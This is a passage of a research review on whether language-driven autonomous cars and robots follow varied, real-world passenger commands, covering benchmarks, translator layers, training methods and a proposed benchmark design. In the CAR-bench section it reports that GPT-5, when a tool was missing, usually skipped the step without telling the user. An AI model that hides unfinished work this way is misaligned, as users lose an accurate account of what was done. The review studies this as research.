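The gap between benchmark instructions and real commands matters more if misunderstood words cause crashes than if they cause only detours. Hamid and colleagues regard wording as "a distinct input-channel failure mode" and more than a matter of user experience. They compare reworded text with the blurred and noisy images used to test vision systems. On this view, a developer who tests the cameras in fog should also test the language input with slang and typos, and build guardrails that stop conflicting orders without rejecting harmless variations in wording.

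The comparison is limited because a blurred image can hide a pedestrian, while a car that misunderstands a badly worded instruction can still see what is in front of it. A wrong turn made safely is mostly an inconvenience. If one command in twenty goes wrong and each mistake adds three minutes, the user is delayed by an average of a minute and a half over ten commands.

ICR-Drive's template results mostly support the milder view. With the invented mix, LMDrive's route completion on short routes falls from 74.9 to 65.6, but its infraction score only slips from 0.935 to 0.931. BEVDriver's route completion on long routes falls from 59.7 to 48.4 while its infraction score improves, which can happen when a car leaves the route early.

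On short routes, LMDrive's infraction score fell from 0.935 to 0.846 when GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions and to 0.841 when it added typos, even though the car covered 18% and 14% less of the route, respectively. More violations over a shorter distance suggest that the wording disturbed the driving itself, which is possible when one network processes the words and images together. A single set of runs can't establish this, and the infraction score doesn't distinguish a collision from running a red light.

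Obedience and safety are also hard to separate when the instruction is about safety. Someone who shouts "stop" because a cyclist is coming needs the car to obey at once. In the test by Liu and colleagues, reworded hazard warnings led to collisions, and in the test by Carton and colleagues, wrong commands could send an agent towards a wall. Keeping speech away from the planner avoids these dangers, but then a passenger who sees a hazard first cannot warn the car.

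Current tests are large enough to measure how often an agent follows instructions, but too small to measure crash risk at the rates that matter on the road. A few hundred runs can show that an agent misses one request in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one command in 10,000 leads to a collision would require about 30,000 commands in a row without a collision, all worded the way passengers would word them.

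## Can training or a translating step close the gap?

Engineers can keep a passenger's wording from spoiling the driving by rewriting the command before the planner receives it, or by training the planner to handle the original wording. Rewriting removes most differences in phrasing, but it can also remove detail, and its mistakes are hard to detect. Training helps most when the examples pair the same scene with different instructions that call for different actions. So far, researchers have tested the training methods on fixed commands, machine-written sentences, annotators' labels or tasks they designed themselves, not on what passengers say.

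### Putting a translator in front of the planner

In a translating layer, a speech recogniser first turns the passenger's words into text. A language model then receives the text, usually with a list of what the planner can do and some facts about the trip. The model outputs a canonical instruction, a discrete command or a short program, which the planner carries out. For example, "Okay, so, um, you'll want to be going left in a bit, at those lights" might become "Turn left at the lights", or just LEFT.

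Talk2Drive (Cui and colleagues, 2023) put a translating step in a real car. A language model received the transcribed command along with information such as the weather and traffic, and wrote a program that adjusted how the car drove. The system also stored earlier commands and feedback, so "drive faster" could come to mean different things for different people. In LaMPilot (Ma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in a highway simulator, the language model writes a program using a fixed set of driving functions.

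*Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning* (2024) deals with an earlier step, working out what a command requires of the car. Language models answer yes-or-no questions about each command, such as whether the car needs its outside sensors or a network connection to carry it out. The answers could help a car send "play some jazz" and "pull over after the bridge" to different systems, but they don't specify a manoeuvre.

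At best, a translating step gives the planner only the kind of input it trained on. With the invented mix of commands from the previous section, LMDrive scored 61.4 on short routes, compared with 70.4 for canonical instructions alone. A translator that perfectly restored the paraphrased and misspelt instructions would raise the score to 0.8 × 70.40 + 0.2 × 55.22 = 67.4. The remaining three-point gap comes from vague instructions, which don't state the direction, so rewriting can't restore it.

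A translator also has to be quite accurate to help. Suppose, as before, that a planner succeeds on 99% of canonical instructions and 90% of all others, and that every wrong translation leads to a failure. If the translator is right with probability c, success on the other instructions becomes c × 0.99. This exceeds 90% only if c is above about 0.91, so a translator that gets more than about one command in eleven wrong lowers the success rate. Translating instructions that are already canonical can only lower it, so the car should pass those on unchanged.

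### Lost detail and mistakes that look clean

The narrower the translator's output, the more of the command it has to leave out. If the passenger says "park behind the grey car" and the planner accepts only PARK, the vehicle may stop in front of the grey car or across the street from it. The translator could keep the whole phrase, but then the planner has to find the grey car, and its input is less uniform. Translating the command into a program has the same limit, because the program can refer to the grey car only if someone has written a function that takes an object as its argument.

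A translator that receives only text also can't determine what "here" or "that one" refers to, and adding a camera may not be enough. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model use a wheeled robot's camera image to choose simple commands such as "turn left", which a second network carried out. This approach performed poorly on all types of task. The model misjudged the layout of the scene and couldn't predict a command's effect before the robot carried it out, so mistakes accumulated. The experiment used an off-the-shelf model and a small robot, but a car that translates "just past that white van" into a series of simple commands would face the same difficulty.

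The most worrying translation errors look like clean input. If the translator turns "left" into "Turn right at the lights", the planner receives a well-formed instruction with no sign that it may be wrong, whereas a garbled sentence might have made the car hesitate.

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant in which a language model proposes each action and fixed code makes the decisive checks. Such code can enforce a rule that the car must ask before taking a particular action, but it can't detect a right turn when the passenger meant left, because a legal right turn breaks no rule. To catch that error, the car would have to repeat its interpretation to the passenger or keep the original words for comparison.

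### How well do in-car assistants handle unclear requests?

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests something close to a translator. It gives a language model 58 software tools for navigation, charging, windows, lights and other functions of a simulated car, plus 19 rules to follow. A second language model plays the user and types requests. The car doesn't drive, so the benchmark measures how well models turn requests into actions, but not how well a planner carries them out.

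The original benchmark has 240 tasks. In 100 of them, the assistant has everything it needs. In another 90, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or its result, and the assistant should admit that it can't do what the user wants. The other 50 are deliberately ambiguous. The assistant should first look for the answer itself, for example in the user's stored preferences, and ask only if several options remain. An unnecessary question counts as a failure. So does a wrong action that the assistant later corrects, because a window or light that changes unexpectedly could distract the driver.

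In one ambiguous task, the user asks the assistant to open the sunroof without saying how far. The stored preference is 50%, but the assistant in the published example never looks it up and opens the sunroof fully.

Each model tried every task three times. The table shows the share of ambiguous tasks that the models solved at least once and the share they solved every time:

| Model | At least once in three tries | All three tries |
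|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 (with reasoning) | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (without reasoning) | 34% | 22% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the online leaderboard of Kirmayr and colleagues, who have since enlarged the benchmark to 254 tasks, 56 of them ambiguous.

GPT-5's percentages mean that it solved 18 of the 50 ambiguous tasks every time, 16 only sometimes and 16 never. The tasks it solved only sometimes would be especially frustrating in a car, because a request that worked yesterday might fail today. Premature actions caused about 90% of the ambiguous-task failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed for GPT-5. The model acted on a guess, or asked the user, before gathering the information available to it.

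The tasks with missing tools are relevant to lost detail. If a planner can't choose a parking space, the translator should say so when someone asks to park behind the grey car. GPT-5 admitted the limit in all three tries on 60% of the tasks with missing tools. In most of the failures the researchers examined, it left out the step it couldn't perform and didn't tell the user.

Without help, newer models did not solve the ambiguous tasks much more reliably. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 39.3% of them in all three tries. They had a language model compare successful and failed attempts and write reusable advice, such as when to check the car's current state. With this advice added to its prompt, GPT-5.5 solved 94.6% of the ambiguous tasks every time. But the advice came partly from attempts at the same tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how well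 the method would work on new requests.

A better test used 30 hidden tasks of the benchmark's various types. With the advice, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70% of them in all three tries, up from 50% without it. That is only about six more tasks, but it suggests that much of the problem is that models don't reliably do what they already can. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the lights when the low beams are already on. With the advice, the assistant checked the lights, inferred that the user probably meant the high beams, and asked for confirmation.

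Speed is another obstacle. In the test by Kirmayr and colleagues, GPT-5 took an average of 22.7 seconds per step, which is nearly as much notice as the passenger recorded by Martinez-Sanchez and Greer typically gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning took only 1.1 seconds but was much less reliable. A car could use a fast model for "turn left" and a slower one for "find me somewhere to eat near the museum", if it can identify which requests are urgent.

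The simulated user is the main reason for caution with all these scores. It follows a script and types instead of speaking, and the test included no commands from real passengers. The simulated user's own mistakes were the only cause of failure for 4 of the 50 ambiguous tasks in a five-try run with GPT-5.

### Is it worth keeping the sentence as well as the command?

If a translator gives the planner a reliable LEFT command, the passenger's full sentence may add little. *NudgeVAD* (Yang, Chen and Chen, May 2026) tested this on doScenes, the real driving recordings for which annotators wrote what they would have told a taxi driver.

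They used a planner that predicts three paths, for left, right and straight, and lets a discrete command choose one. They then froze the planner and added a branch that turns the annotator's sentence into a correction:

final path = planner's path + correction from the sentence

The correction starts at zero, so at first the system drives exactly like the original planner. Any change in its driving during training must come from the added branch.

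In one version of the test, software worked out the command from the car's past motion and the map. In the other, the command was random, both in training and in the test. The table gives the average displacement error over six seconds, in metres:

| Discrete command | Planner trained further without sentences | With the sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.729 | 2.726 | 0.003 |
| Random | 3.118 | 2.806 | 0.312 |

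The sentence reduced the error by three millimetres when the command was reliable and by 31 centimetres when it was random, presumably because the sentence was then the only dependable source of the direction. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Compared with the planner before its extra training, the sentence branch seemed to reduce the error by 19 centimetres even with reliable commands, but extra training without any sentences reduced it by 42 centimetres.

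These results support giving the planner both the translated command and the original words, as a safeguard against translation errors. At real junctions, Qwen-Drive also responded far better to a sentence with a discrete command than to the sentence alone. However, Yang and colleagues trained their model with random commands, which are like the output of a very bad translator, so the model could learn to disregard them. If a translator were wrong only 5% of the time, the planner might learn to rely on it, and the sentence might then be too weak to correct its errors, but nobody has tested this.

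The sentence didn't fully replace a good command either. The error with a random command and the sentence (2.806) was still higher than with a reliable command and no sentence (2.729). The doScenes annotators, unlike a passenger, also knew how the drive went. Displacement error hardly reflects details such as which car to park behind, and Yang and colleagues found that a lower error didn't always mean the path followed the instruction better.

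### Why more rewordings may not be enough

The obvious way to prepare a planner for varied language is to train it on many wordings of each instruction. Shao and colleagues trained LMDrive on eight wordings for each type of instruction, but its score on short routes still fell by about 15 points when Hamid and colleagues reworded the instructions. A few hundred wordings per type might well reduce that loss.

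But rewordings teach a model only that different sentences can mean the same thing, not that it should act differently when the meaning changes. If the images already show that the driver is about to turn left, a model can ignore the instruction whether it was trained on eight wordings or eight hundred. More recordings of real navigation prompts won't necessarily help either. Fine-tuning on app directions made paths more accurate, but most of the improvement didn't depend on the words.

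Glossop and colleagues express this as the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o), where a is the action, ℓ the instruction and o what the robot sees. It measures, in bits, how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who has already seen the scene. If every training example for a scene shows a left turn, the value is zero, however many sentences describe that turn. If the examples show a left turn, a right turn, driving straight on and stopping equally often, and each sentence fits only one of them, the value is two bits.

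They also derive a lower bound. Let k be a simple command, such as "turn left", that summarises the action, and let H stand for uncertainty in bits. Then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(k | o) − H(k | ℓ, o)

The first term grows when the same scene appears with many different simple commands, and the second shrinks when each full instruction clearly points to one of those commands. So the training data should pair each scene with several instructions that lead to different actions, and each instruction should make clear which action to take. Glossop and colleagues present this as motivation for their method, not as proof that a model trained this way will follow instructions.

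### Several instructions for one scene

A recording contains only what the driver did, so researchers have to create the actions the driver could have taken instead. For SimLingo, Renz and colleagues created them in the CARLA simulator with a method they call Action Dreaming. They saved the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles during ordinary drives. For each saved moment, a program used a simple model of how a car moves to calculate other paths the car could have taken. The other vehicles kept to their recorded paths.

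The new paths include lane changes, speed changes and driving towards particular objects, such as a traffic cone. Some are deliberately dangerous, because they help show whether the model has understood an unusual instruction. Each path has a matching instruction and is labelled safe or unsafe. A flag in the prompt sets whether the model plans a path for every instruction or rejects unsafe ones. Half of the training examples came from these invented paths and half from normal driving.

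As reported earlier, the share of instructions that the predicted path satisfied rose from 28% to 73%. The paper's text gives the 28% figure, but its results by category average 24.5%. A model trained only on CARLA's own commands was weakest at lane changes, satisfying only 3% of those requests compared with 56% of requests to go faster.

This is the best evidence from driving that alternative instructions help, but the model predicted these paths without driving them. The same software generated both the training and test instructions, although for different simulated towns. In the live simulation by You and colleagues, SimLingo rarely completed both of two opposing requests but did much better under looser criteria, so the training may have taught it what to do without making it reliable at completing requests.

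Action Dreaming needs a simulator, which knows exactly where everything is. CAST, short for "Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories", works with ordinary recordings, though its authors applied it to a wheeled robot and a robot arm and not to cars. For the wheeled robot, it has these steps:

1. A program cuts each recorded drive into pieces such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how sharply the robot's heading changes.
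2. A small network learns to carry out these simple commands.
3. At the points between pieces, a vision-language model looks at the image and suggests something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching simple command.
4. The small network produces a short path for that command, which becomes an alternative ending to the recording.
5. The final model trains on the original and alternative endings together.

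Across 27 navigation tasks in an office, a kitchen and a park, the final model did 27% better than an otherwise identical model trained without the alternative endings. The paper also describes this as roughly doubling the success rate, so the 27% is presumably in percentage points. With the robot arm, success also doubled when there were several objects to choose from. When there was only one plausible task, the two models did about equally well, as one would expect if the extra training mainly teaches the model to use the words of the instruction.

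Human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative labels as correct, and many of the bad ones came with paths that would probably have ended in a collision. The robot still avoided obstacles well, but a carmaker would want to filter out such examples, which Action Dreaming can do with its simulator's collision checks. The robot also had trouble with moving obstacles, which a car on a city street constantly has to avoid before resuming its route. When a person walked in front of the robot in the morning, its success rate fell from 63% to 37%, often because it avoided the person and then didn't return to its task.

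### Training on instructed scenes with Vega

Vega's training instructions describe only what the recorded driver did, so the dataset doesn't show the same scene with different outcomes. To strengthen the link between words and motion, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model to generate an image of what the camera would show after the planned drive. An image contains far more information than a few path points, so each example gives the model much more feedback.

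Without the image task, driving quality fell sharply, from 77.9 to 51.8 on the first version of the NAVSIM planning benchmark. A simpler model trained on the same instructed scenes without the image task scored about 60 and often produced paths that didn't match the instruction. Training on instructed scenes alone was not enough in this experiment. Zuo and colleagues don't report what share of its instructions Vega followed.

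### Amplifying the effect of the words

Guidance methods increase the influence of an instruction when the model is already running. The model plans once with the instruction and once without it, and software exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω × (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the plan without the instruction, a₁ the plan with it, and ω the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, the result is a₁. If an instruction to move left shifts the end of the path by half a metre, ω = 3 shifts it by 1.5 metres. Chen and colleagues used the same formula in Cartender with a factor between 0 and 1, to weaken instructions that didn't suit the scene.

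*When Vision Overrides Language* applies this to robot arms under the name Counterfactual Action Guidance. In simulation, the researchers gave robots feasible new instructions in familiar scenes. The model π0.5 carried out 13.2% of them. Guidance raised this to 16.8% when the same model produced a₀ by running without its instruction, and to 21.7% when a separate model trained on images alone produced it. The robot also reverted to its old task less often, in 36% of trials instead of 61%. Running two models took about 133 milliseconds per plan instead of 80 and nearly doubled the memory needed.

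Guidance and extra training data both helped. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with no, one or two demonstrations of each of four less familiar tasks, and ran ten trials per task on a real arm. Adding up the four tasks gives:

| Demonstrations per task | Successes without guidance, of 40 | With guidance, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations without guidance worked slightly better than one demonstration with guidance. This suggests treating guidance as a supplement to better data, although each condition had only 40 trials.

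For cars, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, replaced the second run of the model with a calculation done in advance. They trained a model based on SimLingo's design and left out the command in some of the examples. They then averaged the model's internal features over all training examples with the same command. Subtracting the overall average gives a direction that stands for, say, "turn left". While driving, the software adds a small amount of it:

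new features = features + 0.1 × (average for this command − overall average)

On Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 65.8% to 71.2%, and the driving score rose from 86.1 to 87.2. The method took no longer than running SimLingo normally. Guidance with two runs had a success rate of 70.9%, but it took 564 milliseconds instead of 295, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly four metres in the extra time.

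The gain in success is plausible but uncertain. SimLingo's success rate had a spread of 3.9 points over three training runs. The baseline is Renz and colleagues' published figure, and Hu and colleagues trained their version differently, without the questions, commentary and invented paths, so some of the gain may come from the training. Bench2Drive also doesn't test opposed requests.

The two guidance studies differ on whether leaving out instructions during training helps. Hu and colleagues got their best results by leaving out the command in 30% of the training examples. In the robot-arm study, a model trained with instructions randomly left out became much worse at following them, and its success on one set of tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. This kind of training may work better with six fixed commands than with free sentences, but neither study compares the two.

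Guidance can only amplify a response that already exists. In the Waymo recordings that You and colleagues used, the reference paths for two opposed requests were on average 11 to 22 times as far apart as the models' predictions. Even if every difference between predictions pointed in the right direction, the guidance weight ω would have to be 11 to 22 to close the gap. Hu and colleagues found that values above 5 led to abrupt steering and hard braking. A planner that barely responds to words therefore needs different training before guidance can help.

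Precomputed directions also share the translator's problem with detail. They work because one dataset has only six commands and the other has three. "Left after the grey car" has no precomputed average, so software would have to treat it as a plain left turn. Hu and colleagues leave complex instructions to future work.

### Results from cars, robots and real people

The methods differ in how close their tests came to a passenger in a car:

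| Method | Tested on | Source of the test instructions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Dreaming | Simulated driving, with paths predicted only | Software | 28% to 73% of instructions satisfied |
| Vega | Recorded driving | A vision-language model | No measured rate of following |
| Latent-centroid steering | Simulated and recorded driving | Fixed commands | 65.8% to 71.2% of routes successful |
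| NudgeVAD | Recorded driving | Annotators who had watched the clip | 0.003 to 0.312 metres less error |
| CAST | Wheeled robot and robot arm | The researchers | Success roughly doubled |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | Simulated and real robot arms | The researchers | 13.2% to 21.7% success in simulation |

NudgeVAD came closest to natural language among the training methods, because people wrote its instructions freely. Talk2Drive came closest to real use of all the systems in this section, since people spoke commands to a moving car. But its main measure, how often drivers took over, also depends on their comfort and the car's overall performance, so it doesn't show how often the translator misunderstood them.

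Any method that makes a planner respond more strongly to commands also makes wrong commands more dangerous. If a speech recogniser transcribes "left" as "right", guidance will push the car more firmly to the right. Carton and colleagues found in 2021 that the agent with a perfect score on correct commands was the least safe with wrong ones. Developers who combine a translator with a more responsive planner should therefore test the two together, with realistic translation errors, because each could look safe on its own.

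## How could benchmarks be extended to cover real commands?

No driving benchmark yet gives an agent the commands passengers really use and also checks whether the car did what they wanted, but most of the parts exist separately. You and colleagues check the manoeuvre in Language2Drive, but their CARLA tasks use short template sentences. Hamid and colleagues vary the wording in ICR-Drive but score only how well the car drove the route. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded real speech, though from one passenger. A fuller benchmark could combine these parts in six steps:

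| Step | What exists | What is proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect commands before the action | A recording system, used with one passenger | Many speakers, stored as audio and text |
| 2. Vary length and qualifiers separately | Rewrites that can change both at once | A grid of 24 variants |
| 3. Label the manoeuvres each variant permits | Legal options logged at 321 junction encounters | Labels for each wording in each scene, with credit for asking |
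| 4. Include opposed instructions | 64 pairs in CARLA | The same pairs in all 24 variants |
| 5. Choose measures | Paired success, changed outcomes, route completion | Needless questions and a correction for chance |
| 6. Weight by observed frequency | Counts for one passenger | Weights from many speakers, next to the unweighted results |

### Two precedents: CheckList and LIBERO-Plus

Software engineers often test a program by its inputs and outputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied this "behavioural testing" to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), with a method and tool called CheckList. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with a known answer. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, such as adding a typo. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move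 the output in a known direction.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried these tests on software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Three commercial systems misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a user study, people using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

All three types of test apply to driving. A canonical instruction is a minimum functionality test, a longer version of the same request is an invariance test, and an opposed instruction is a directional test. Removing a qualifier fits none of them, because the scene determines whether the car should behave differently.

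A robot benchmark shows the problem with testing only rewordings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of simulated tasks for robot arms, including the camera angle, the lighting and the instruction. Of its 10,030 tasks, 1,537 have instructions rewritten by a language model. Across ten models, rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

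Fei and colleagues then checked whether the models were using the instructions. Leaving the instruction blank barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. The arm usually still went for the original object, so the model had seemed robust partly because it ignored the instructions.

A driving benchmark should use each scene for several requests, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed while ignoring the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, when OpenVLA-OFT was given no instructions, it succeeded on 98.2% of one group of tasks but only 10.0% of a group in which every task used the same scene.

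Researchers still report the LIBERO-Plus language score by itself. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 80.1% for its method, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier one. *APT* (2026) reports 77.6% and argues that this score and its 80.1% on rearranged objects indicate reliable instruction following. But OpenVLA-OFT often ignores its instructions and still scored 79.5% and 74.2% on the same two tests.

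### Collecting commands before the car acts

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have solved most of the technical problems of collecting passengers' instructions. Their system records data from a front camera, a satellite positioning receiver, the passenger's microphone and the navigation app's audio, using a shared clock. An instruction becomes active only once the passenger has finished saying it, so an agent tested on these recordings can't receive words before they are spoken. The instruction stays active until the manoeuvre is complete or the passenger gives another one.

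In separate drives, a computer voice announced a legal manoeuvre chosen at random at each junction. A larger collection could keep the random choice but have passengers give the instructions. A screen would show the passenger the target as an arrow on a map, and the passenger would direct the car there. Choosing targets at random prevents the request from being predictable from the destination, and leaving words off the map avoids influencing how passengers phrase their requests.

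It is better to record a few commands each from many people than many from a few. Commands from one person resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number from different people. If each person gives m commands and ρ measures how alike one person's commands are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

effective number of commands = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, 1,000 commands from 40 people (25 each) are equivalent to about 172 independent commands, while 1,000 from 200 people (five each) are equivalent to about 556.

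The benchmark should store the audio with two transcripts, one checked by a person and one taken directly from a speech recogniser. If an agent does well with the checked transcript but badly with the raw one, its failures come from recognition errors rather than from how the commands are phrased.

### Varying length and qualifiers separately

Real commands differ in many ways at once, so finding out which difference matters requires a controlled set of variants. Direction, distance and place can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Writing each combination with no extra words, with about five and with about fifteen gives 24 variants.

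Words added to lengthen a command must not add information about the manoeuvre. For example, "In 200 metres, turn left at the lights" has eight words. A medium version puts "Okay, so could you please" in front. A long version has 23 words: "Okay, if you don't mind, in 200 metres, turn left at the lights, I always forget how busy it gets around this time."

Consider one task from start to finish. The car is 200 metres from a junction with traffic lights, where it may turn left, turn right or go straight on. There is also a side street on the left, 120 metres ahead. The passenger wants to turn left at the lights, and the opposed request is to turn right there. The table gives the shortest wording of each combination:

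| Qualifiers kept | Wording for the left turn | What it permits | What the right-turn version permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | "In 200 metres, turn left at the lights." | Left at the lights | Right at the lights |
| Direction, place | "Turn left at the lights." | Left at the lights | Right at the lights |
| Direction, distance | "In 200 metres, turn left." | Left at the lights | Right at the lights |
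| Direction | "Turn left." | Side street, or left at the lights | Right at the lights |
| Distance, place | "In 200 metres, turn at the lights." | Left or right at the lights | Same sentence |
| Place | "Turn at the lights." | Left or right at the lights | Same sentence |
| Distance | "In 200 metres, make a turn." | Left or right at the lights | Same sentence |
| None | "Make a turn." | Side street, or either turn at the lights | Same sentence |

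The command here is still clear without the distance if the passenger mentions the lights. "Turn right" is clear because there is only one right turn, but "turn left" is ambiguous.

Without a direction, the left and right requests become the same sentence, so the task has 12 different combinations of content instead of 16, and 36 wordings instead of 48. A tester could skip the duplicates, or run them anyway to measure how much the car's driving varies when the instruction stays the same.

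### Labelling what each wording permits

A map can supply the legal manoeuvres, but people have to decide which of them a command fits. Many would take a bare "turn left" to mean the next turning, which here is the side street. Several people should therefore see the scene from the car, read or hear the command, and mark where they would go. The command is clear if nearly all of them agree. Otherwise, the label should include every manoeuvre that a substantial share chose.

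Labellers should be given only the information available to the agent. Reviewers in You et al. checked that the camera images and shared context contained enough information to identify each target, such as a numbered parking space. A petrol station that isn't yet visible in the camera images shouldn't count as a usable landmark.

These labels also make it possible to score questions, which Language2Drive doesn't do. One possible scoring scheme is:

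| What the car does | One manoeuvre fits | Several fit | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out a manoeuvre that fits | Success | A guess, counted separately | – |
| Asks | Needless question | Success, if it then carries out the answer | Success |
| Takes a safe default | Missed request | Acceptable, counted separately | Success |

Suppose the labellers disagree about which turn "turn left" means in the example. At 40 km/h, the car reaches the side street in about 11 seconds. If a question and answer take seven seconds, the car can ask "Here, or at the lights?" and still make either turn. If the answer comes late, a sensible default is to drive on towards the lights, where the car can still turn left.

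A scripted passenger could answer the agent's questions after a fixed delay and supply only the missing qualifier. The passenger would answer a vague question such as "What do you mean?" by repeating the original command, so that asking it wouldn't help the agent. For agents that can't ask questions, testers should mark questions as "not available" and score the driving as usual.

### Keeping opposed instructions in every variant

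If the benchmark gave full credit for any permitted manoeuvre, an agent that ignored the words could do well. For example, an agent that always turns left at the lights would succeed on all nine clear wordings of the left request and all 15 wordings that permit several manoeuvres, which is 24 of 36 wordings, or 67%.

Under the proposed scheme, the same agent succeeds on only 9 of the 21 clear wordings. It has no paired successes because it fails every clear request to turn right. All 15 of its successes on unclear wordings count as guesses.

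*When Vision Overrides Language* scores each robot twice, once for doing the task in the new instruction and once for doing the task it had practised in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT did the new task 0.4% of the time and the practised one 78.6% of the time. It would also be useful for a driving benchmark to report how often the car did the opposite of what the user asked. This would help distinguish agents that drive badly from those that drive well but go to the wrong place.

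### Choosing the measures

Success under every wording of a task is the strictest measure, but it gets harder with each wording added. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time under each wording, independently of the others, would pass all three of three wordings 86% of the time, but all nine of nine only 63% of the time. Every task should therefore have the same number of clear wordings for this measure.

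The worst case is the kind of wording with the lowest success rate. To avoid exaggerating the problem, testers can identify it using the runs from one seed and report its success rate using only the other seeds.

The share of requests whose outcome changes with the wording needs a correction for chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time regardless of wording, three independent runs, one per wording, will include both successes and failures with probability 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 48%. A raw rate of 48% could then mean that wording has no effect. Repeating one wording under three seeds measures how often outcomes change by chance, and only the excess over that rate is evidence of an effect.

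Averages can also hide differences that cancel out. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two robot controllers on the same tasks with altered camera views. On 31 tasks only the first controller succeeded, and on 28 only the second did, so their success rates were almost equal even though their outcomes differed on 59 tasks. A driving agent could likewise have similar success rates with two wordings of the same commands but succeed on different tasks.

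Route completion is worth keeping because it is easy to compute and makes results comparable with LangAuto. Benchmarks should also report the share of clear instructions that led to a needless question and, separately, the share of unclear instructions that led to a useful one. An agent would get 100% on both rates by always asking and 0% on both by never asking.

Merging all of this into one number would be a mistake. You et al. also publish a combined score for language and driving. On that score, Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first in their reconstructed scenes with 9.22 out of 100, although it never completed both requests of a pair. SimLingo, the only agent that did, ranks third with 7.58.

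### Weighting by how people speak

The weighted average described earlier requires data on how often passengers use each variant. The published counts come from one recorded passenger, who never mentioned a distance, so using them would give all 12 variants with a distance a weight of zero and exclude half of the grid from the average.

The counts also cover only one type of content at a time. The weight for "turn left at the lights" depends on how often people give a direction and a place together without a distance. Multiplying the separate frequencies would give the wrong weight if people tend to give either a direction or a place. With many speakers, the benchmark could compute each person's mix of command types and average over people, so that talkative passengers don't dominate. The unweighted table should always appear next to the weighted score, because a taxi company's passengers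 may speak differently from a carmaker's.

A benchmark that estimates reliability must also keep its easy tasks, since most commands in a car may be easy. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of the models solved. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but the score no longer estimates how often a model succeeds on ordinary tasks.

### What would it cost?

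The full grid is large:

24 variants × 64 pairs × 2 instructions × 3 seeds = 9,216 runs per agent

Language2Drive used 384 runs, with time limits that average about 130 seconds of simulated driving. At that average, 9,216 runs could take up to 332 hours. Seven simulators running in parallel at real-time speed would need about two days to test each agent, or longer if the model is slow.

Sampling can sharply reduce the number of runs. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* tested every model on the same 1,506 tasks, 15% of LIBERO-Plus. The driving benchmark could use the canonical wording of each pair of requests plus three other variants, chosen so that every length and every qualifier appears about equally often. That would take 4 × 64 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 runs, a sixth of the full grid.

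The smaller design can still show whether long commands or a missing place reduces performance. It provides little information about any single variant, since each non-canonical one appears in only about eight pairs. It would also be weak at detecting combined effects, such as long commands reducing performance only when the place is missing. If such an effect appears in the sample, researchers can run the relevant part of the full grid with new seeds.

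### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of canonical instructions and 70% of long ones. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs per condition. Telling 80% from 75% would take about 1,090.

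Matched runs can reduce these numbers. In a matched pair, the scene and seed are the same and only the wording differs. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the canonical wording succeeds, and c the share in which only the long wording does. The number of pairs required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 12% and c is 2%, the difference is still ten points, but about 102 pairs are enough, which means 204 runs instead of 580. Matching helps because a scene that is easy under one wording tends to be easy under the other. If the two outcomes were unrelated, b would be 24% and c 14%, and the formula would again give 290 pairs. CARLA doesn't always repeat a run exactly, so the number of runs needed would lie between 204 and 580.

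These formulas assume that the runs, or matched pairs of runs, are independent. In the full grid, each variant has 384 runs, but each pair of requests supplies six of them, all in the same scene, so the formula for speakers applies here too. If ρ is 0.3, the 384 runs give about as much information as 154 independent ones, which is too few for an unmatched comparison of 80% with 70%.

Solving this would take more scenes rather than more seeds. With 64 pairs and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number can't exceed 64 / 0.3, or about 213, however often the simulator repeats them. You et al. wrote 128 pairs, of which 119 load in their simulator, and using all 119 would raise the effective number to about 286.

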